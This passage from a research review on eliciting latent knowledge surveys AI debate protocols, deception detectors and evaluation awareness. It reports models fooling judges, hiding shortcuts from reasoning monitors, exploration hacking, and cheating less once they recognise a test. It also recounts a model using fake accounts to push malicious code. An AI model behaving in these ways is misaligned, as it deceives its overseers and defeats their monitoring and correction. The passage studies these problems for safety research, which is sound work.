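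A model could check a thousand steps one by one, so a real obfuscated argument would have to be much longer. Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they were studying. They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could establish by writing out the whole argument for someone to check. Debate might still help with arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but much less than the 2018 theorem suggested.

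### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and show how much debate can do within it. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw in about the time Alice took to write the argument, because she must state every part of it. The honest debater therefore needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

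People don't always agree, so another version treats their judgements as probabilities. Suppose Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a sample of people look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction. The number of judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's opinions.

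Alice must be able to produce an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. This may be impractical even when she knows the answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short when written for an AI judge but far too long to write out for a human one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols in which a single model makes the argument without an opponent.

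### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments that are too long to write out. Their protocol doesn't require Bob to find the flaw, only to express the right amount of doubt:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that the correct answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward that is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
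2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Bob has been inconsistent. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses if she predicted the opposite.
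5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with higher stakes.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice's last bet depends on how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins on these bets. Obfuscation doesn't help Alice win, as we can see by dividing the thousand-step argument into ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. Bob knows that there is one flaw but not where it is, so he gives each part a 90% chance of being sound. Alice chooses a part. Bob gives each of its sections a 99% chance, and then each step of the section she chooses a 99.9% chance. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing from comparisons between them. If she bets that the step she finally chooses is more likely to be sound than Bob said, she wins 0.001 units 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.999 units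 once, for an average of zero.

An honest Alice can beat a Bob who gives false probabilities. Either he contradicts himself, or he stays consistent until the human judgement contradicts him. The stakes rise each round so that Alice's final gain outweighs her earlier losses.

#### What the theorem requires

An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim and her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*.

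Suppose two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the conclusion depends on what the majority show. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which makes *ρ* equal to 4. An argument with ten parts that must all be sound has a *ρ* of 10, since a single flaw makes the argument fail and there may be only a 10% chance that any given part contains the flaw. Long mathematical proofs are therefore much harder for this protocol than conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence.

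If the conditions hold and there are *d* rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. If Alice answers correctly only some of the time, Bob has a strategy that limits her to roughly that fraction of this minimum. A developer could therefore tell from Alice's average winnings whether training had worked. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like *ρᵈ*. For three rounds, that is 64 if *ρ* is 4 and 1,000 if *ρ* is 10.

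The conditions protect honest provers, and the limit on dishonest provers holds without them. If the conditions fail, the protocol may reject a true answer, but Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice from gaining on average. This is a sensible way for a safety method to fail, but it could make the method useless for many questions if models know the answers only through delicate arguments.

Other limits matter more in practice. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the correct answers, so it shows developers that a good Bob exists but not how to build him. The guarantee covers average winnings over many questions, which is weaker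 than guaranteeing a correct verdict in each debate. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of the present authors found and corrected it.

Training may not find the strategies that the theorem describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games. The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. The theorem is about the best strategies, not how to learn them, so these results don't refute it, but they do mean that developers can't rely on the theorem alone.

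### When the debaters have a hidden text

Many early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues had models debate which digit was in a picture, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later experiments used questions about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer such questions, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first gains in judges' accuracy from training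 models to debate.

In such experiments the judge may benefit mainly because the debaters show her the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when she can read the text herself. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and others tested debates in mathematics, coding and logic without a hidden text. They found smaller benefits, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

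This difference matters for ELK. Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal can't be false. A genuine pixel or quotation meets this condition. The vault's owner already has the footage, but she lacks the predictor's understanding of it, which nobody can quote to her in a form she can trust.

### When the debaters are simply more able

Elasky and colleagues tested programming and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. In debate, a stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues without a critic. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving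 everything.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
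| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

A more able debater wasn't enough to make debate help. The last pair has a larger gap in ability than the first, but the first benefited and the last did not. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had little or no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both the critic's advantage and whether the judge checks objections before using debate.

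The critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, a judge gains most of her power from a long exchange. The experiment supports asking a capable critic for its opinion, but gives little evidence that debate can help a judge assess an argument too large for her to follow.

#### Human judges

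Carro and colleagues recruited people to judge scientific and technological claims outside their expertise, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides, each making three statements of at most 100 words. The judges chose between two answers before and after reading the debate. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The experiments had 507 participants.

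| Judge | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One expert argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate, then a weighted vote by a group | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate corrected many mistakes, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant. AI judges gained little in most settings, and the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

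An earlier experiment with people, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited both sceptics and people with mainstream views to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI reduced it by 1.3%. After debate, the people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges playing people with similar views were right 78.5% of the time. So the evidence on whether models can replace human judges is mixed.

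*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, which is some indirect evidence that lying is harder. However, the questions were subjective, so the experiment couldn't show that debate leads judges to the truth.

### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but the experiments with Claude, Gemini and Qwen debaters used models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method on mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was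 the remaining share. The judge never saw the correct answers during training, and the researchers used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of her solutions. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's reliability stayed about the same for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

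| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge, with Bob | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the difference between training with a judge and training with correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is only two points, but avoiding the later decline may matter more, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

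These results required limiting Bob's criticisms to at most 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is "probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's work and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, though she also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

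Another test is especially relevant to ELK. Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could evidently learn to tell which solutions were right, but had trouble convincing a weaker judge.

### A safety case and its gaps

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a developer would have to prove to rely on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The developer would have to defend these claims:

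- Training has brought the models close to their best strategies in the debate game.
- Models that play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising much.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

To support the last claim, the sketch describes a setup in which one copy of the AI cannot run code and another is confined to an isolated data centre. The second copy works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. An occasional wrong answer would do limited damage in this setup, whereas in the vault example a single wrong answer could lead to the loss of the diamond.

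The argument needs a debate protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. It also needs people to judge the final, simplest questions reliably enough. The hardest requirement may be ruling out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, so that people don't find out about it.

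Nobody knows how to rule this out. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her rewards don't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Another is to use heuristic explanations, of the kind ARC is trying to develop, to estimate whether training stopped because the models had reached their best strategies or because they had failed to explore. The second approach would make debate depend on progress in reading models' internals.

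Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong case on this basis yet, though they are hopeful. The later training results support parts of their plan but also make its first claim look harder to establish. Guan and Hou's agents didn't learn the strategies that the theory recommends, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic before training worked.

### Knowledge without an argument

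Even if debate worked perfectly, it might miss some of what a model knows. In 2021, ARC gave a counterexample to relying on honest AI assistants, which is that gradient descent may outpace human learning. This applies to ideal debaters too. Barnes and Christiano had described a related limit in 2020. They distinguished knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, and they thought debate probably works poorly for the second kind.

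A reader of *Debate update* suggested that an honest debater could respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a new debate about whether it was suspicious. The reply under the post was that the debater's suspicion might rest on intuition from experience, which would be hard to justify to the judge. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may correctly sense that one approach to a new problem will become messy, without having an argument that a layperson could check.

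Barnes and Christiano still think it plausible that long arguments whose individual steps people could follow would support much of what a model knows, even if the model reached its conclusions differently. For knowledge that no such argument supports, they suggested imitative generalisation, which ARC later rejected because of ontology mismatch.

Prover-estimator debate offers a partial answer, because Bob doesn't have to explain his probabilities. Suppose the predictor has learned from millions of recordings that footage like this usually means someone has tampered with the camera. Bob could give "the diamond is safe" a low probability on that basis alone, and a dishonest Alice would struggle to gain by disputing it. But if the diamond is safe and Alice knows this only from a similar pattern, she can't break her knowledge into steps a person can judge, so the protocol may reject her answer.

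A more serious difficulty is that debate ultimately relies on human judgement. In the theorems in both of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' papers, an answer is correct if it follows from the judgements people would make about individual steps. If people would misjudge a crucial step because they don't understand how the camera could fail, the debaters' best strategy is to predict that mistake, as a human simulator would.

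## Do results on today's models carry over to stronger ones?

Success with probes, audits or debate on current models matters for ELK only if it gives people a reason to trust these methods on later models, whose knowledge they can't check. It might not do so if experimenters labelled their examples wrongly, if training taught the model to satisfy a detector without behaving better, if the model recognised the test, or if stronger models work differently internally.

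### Labelling a lie

To measure how well a lie detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies or honest statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples of *strategic deception*, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They consider this lack the main bottleneck in research on AI deception.

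Deceptive behaviour isn't always strategic. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that wants to play may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. If the dog keeps whining in the same way once its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

Experimenters can vary a model's situation in a similar way, but a simple label often misses what the model did. In one test, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Someone who scored only the letter would record a lie, but a model trying to fool the user would probably not have admitted it. Gemma may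 have been trying both to refuse and to follow the one-letter instruction. Or it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to hide it, in which case a larger model might succeed.

Role-play causes a similar problem. A prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and knows of an incident there. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote its answer in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and racing pulse. This counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, though Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the White House. When they asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher.

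A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini maintained this under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when they showed it convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. By contrast, it almost always dropped a MASK character when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie, even though Gemini contradicts it in every other context. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' criteria for belief is what a model says once experimenters remove a pressure to say the opposite. The Qwen result weakens this criterion, because removing the pressure may also change the belief.

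Taking labels from a model's written reasoning works well when the model writes that it intends to deceive someone. But this method labels a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so a detector trained on those labels may learn only to recognise written admissions. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment that gave two models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model that omits a hint isn't always concealing it, since later research found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them.

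Experimenters have a great advantage over people who study animals because they can rerun a model with a single detail changed. If the model gives the same answer across many wordings of a question, that is often enough to establish what it believes. This check is least reliable when a model lies consistently, because experimenters then have to infer its belief from its behavior in other situations.

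ELK is also less demanding than detecting strategic deception, because the vault's owner wants to know where the diamond is, whatever the model's motives for a false answer. But it matters a great deal whether the model still represents the truth when it gives that answer. The model in the experiments with Alice and Bob did, since probes with correct labels could recover the truth from Bob's prompts. There is much less evidence of this for many of the trained liars that Cooney and colleagues surveyed. A high AUROC on such models shows that a detector agrees with the experimenters' labels, which may not be the same as finding lies.

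### Training against a detector

A developer who has a working detector will be tempted to train the model until the detector stops raising alarms. Google did something like this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and didn't belong to any production model, so the results aren't about Argon itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

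| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and their number grew in proportion to the features in the second row, it would have taken 126 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the change.

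Written reasoning is perhaps the easiest thing for training to change, but experiments show that models can also learn to pass other kinds of detector while the unwanted behaviour continues. A detector's score from before such training then can't be used to predict how well it works afterwards.

The obvious remedy is to keep detectors out of training. Google's policy, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google still uses the monitors' alarms to find and fix training tasks that reward shortcuts. This seems a sensible compromise, because fixing a task removes the incentive to take the shortcut rather than hiding the evidence that the model took it.

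Separation may not be enough, however. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which only a model's final output was penalised, yet most of the penalised material also disappeared from its reasoning. The model still did what the penalty was meant to discourage. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks after being asked not to. Only one model's reasoning matched its actions, and the difference seemed to come from an ordinary training setting unrelated to monitoring. The study was small and preliminary, but it suggests that developers can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence.

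Releasing a model only if it passes a detector also selects for models that pass. This selection pressure is much weaker than in training, since a developer might choose among ten candidates, while training makes a vast number of small adjustments. Developers can therefore reasonably use a detector to reject a model occasionally. But if they keep retraining until a model passes, they can no longer treat the pass as independent evidence.

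### Recognising a test

A model may behave well in an experiment because it detects that it is being tested. The most striking example so far from UK AISI's pre-release tests is Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

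A model may consider that it is being tested without being sure of it, and neither suspicion nor certainty shows that it changed its behaviour. Models also suspect tests when there are none. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for written suspicion of testing in six models and found it in 57–83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of the real sessions it examined from its coding tool Codex. Because suspicion is so much more common in tests than in real use, a model that misbehaved only when it didn't suspect a test would look much safer than it was.

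There is now some evidence that models act differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
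| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This is one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also had the lowest cheating rate on a set of tasks built as traps, at about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for the next best model. On a task not built as a trap, it exploited flaws in the scoring. peralice's impression was that it lied and took advantage of weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 did, and had mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

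Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores whether the signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the judge found this connection in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for test awareness.

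The people who run the tests can disagree about why newer models do better. During a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better when the researchers repeated the scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were trained better or because they knew they were being evaluated.

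Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model could evade an audit to decide how much to trust a clean result. As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a safe model would pass the audit 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model would recognise the audit and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.5%.

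Developers can also make tests harder for models to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and plans to maintain other lines of argument alongside the tests. The best approach is probably to suppress a model's awareness of being tested directly, as Anthropic did by altering Sonnet 4.5's activations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need enough access to a model's internals to do the same. This approach requires interpretability tools that find the right feature, so the behavioural tests then depend on some success at reading what the model knows.

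Test awareness can also mislead probes, even without strategic behavior by the model. Smith and colleagues found that most of the models they tested rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real users. A probe trained on lies from staged scenarios and honest answers from ordinary conversations could therefore learn to detect staging instead of lying. It would appear to work well until a model lied in a realistic setting. Experimenters can guard against this by making the honest examples equally artificial, as von Klinski and colleagues did when they used the same role-play instruction for true and false answers.

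### What changes with scale

Experiments by Boxo and colleagues and by Cooney and colleagues showed that probes generally work better on larger models when the lies are simple. One plausible reason is that stronger models represent more facts, and represent them more distinctly, so a probe has more to find. A weak model's false statement may just be a mistake rather than a lie.

The trend doesn't extend to every kind of lie. Kumar's probes were almost perfect on familiar lies at every size of Gemma 3, which left little room for improvement, but the probe for the largest model failed badly on an unfamiliar kind. The detectors Cooney and colleagues tested also did worse on models trained to lie. The truth seems easier to read from a larger model's activations, but a probe may still detect something that usually accompanies the truth instead of the truth itself.

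The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between models. Larger models usually have more training data and different later training, and chat training made probes worse on sycophantic lies in the experiment by Ying and colleagues. Most of this research uses open models because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones, so there is the least evidence on truth representations for the most capable models.

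Written reasoning is becoming less informative as models improve. UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网 reports that the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. Deception that now needs several written steps might soon need none, as Smith and colleagues anticipated in 2025. Models are also becoming more aware of being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

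In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues described in *Loss of Oversight* how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, which makes the loss more serious. Monitoring still helps when misbehaviour is conspicuous or takes a lot of reasoning.

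Researchers often use a model's written reasoning to confirm what a probe or an autoencoder has found. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, activations will matter more for ELK, but researchers will have less written reasoning to check their interpretations against.

Experimenters can directly test whether results carry over from weaker to stronger models. They could settle on a method using one generation of models, predict its score on the next, and compare the prediction with the result, without adjusting anything in between. A series of correct predictions would be much better evidence than a high score on any single model. But they can check predictions only where somebody knows the right answers, so even a long series would not include the cases that ELK is about.

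### Do the worst cases describe real models?

Theoretical results may also fail to carry over to real models. ARC's counterexamples involve predictors that reason with tidy Bayes nets, and the theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern agents that adopt the best policy after every change in their environment. Neither describes a real model. The results are useful in practice only if real models resemble these cases in the respects that matter, and there is very little direct research on whether they do.

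The assumption that a model has definite beliefs looks doubtful. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a single causal model of the world, but accept that AI systems may not have beliefs that people can interpret. If a line in a prompt can change what Gemini believes about its own identity, its beliefs may depend on the context. The open models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on invented people could also answer a question in one form but not another. An honest reporter for such a model might have no single answer to report. This is a problem for both theory and experiments, since researchers need to specify what the model knows in either case.

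There is better evidence that training produces models that exploit their evaluators. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to satisfy a judge without a critic, it learned to fool the judge while its accuracy fell. The silent shortcuts in Google's training run are similar, because the penalty made them harder for an overseer to see without reducing them. These cases support the theorem about evaluators who make predictable mistakes. They provide little evidence about the more troubling theorem, in which the feedback is perfect and the dishonesty appears only outside training. The closest example is Jayabahu's probe, which had perfect labels and then got almost every new case wrong, but a probe is not a model with goals.

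The theorems assume an agent that adapts whenever its situation changes. Fable 5.2 responded to a single line about benchmarks, while Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to it. If peralice's result holds more widely, newer models are closer to this assumption than older ones, and current models' clumsiness would be a poor reason to dismiss the theorems.

The evidence is less favourable to ARC's assumption that honest translation is long and complicated. A linear probe on one layer can often recover the truth about ordinary facts, and it needs only one weight per activation, or a few thousand numbers for a large language model. For those facts, at least, something close to a direct translator is short. A simulation of human reasoning built from scratch would be far longer, so a penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator.

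That argument has a gap, because a language model already predicts what people think. If its activations represent an evaluator's beliefs as plainly as they represent the facts, probes for the two are equally short and the penalty favors neither. Most probes in the experiment by von Klinski and colleagues followed the truth more than a character's private false belief, which is mildly encouraging. But the experimenters told the model what the character believed, so they didn't test a false belief that the model had inferred.

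Ontology mismatch remains almost untested. Language models may be an unusually easy case, since they learn from text that describes the world in human concepts. ARC's predictor learns to forecast footage, and that training does much less to favor a human concept of a diamond. Researchers could look for a mismatch by training probes with correct labels on a series of increasingly capable predictors, in a field where the facts are known. If the probes began to fail while the predictions kept improving, the models might be using concepts that no longer matched the labels. However, a simple probe could also fail because the same concepts had become harder to read.

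In ARC's game, a counterexample counts if it is possible, but a developer deciding how much to worry about it also needs to know how often real training produces something like it. Researchers have to study real models to learn that, and they then face the same problems with labels, training pressure and test awareness as other empirical researchers.
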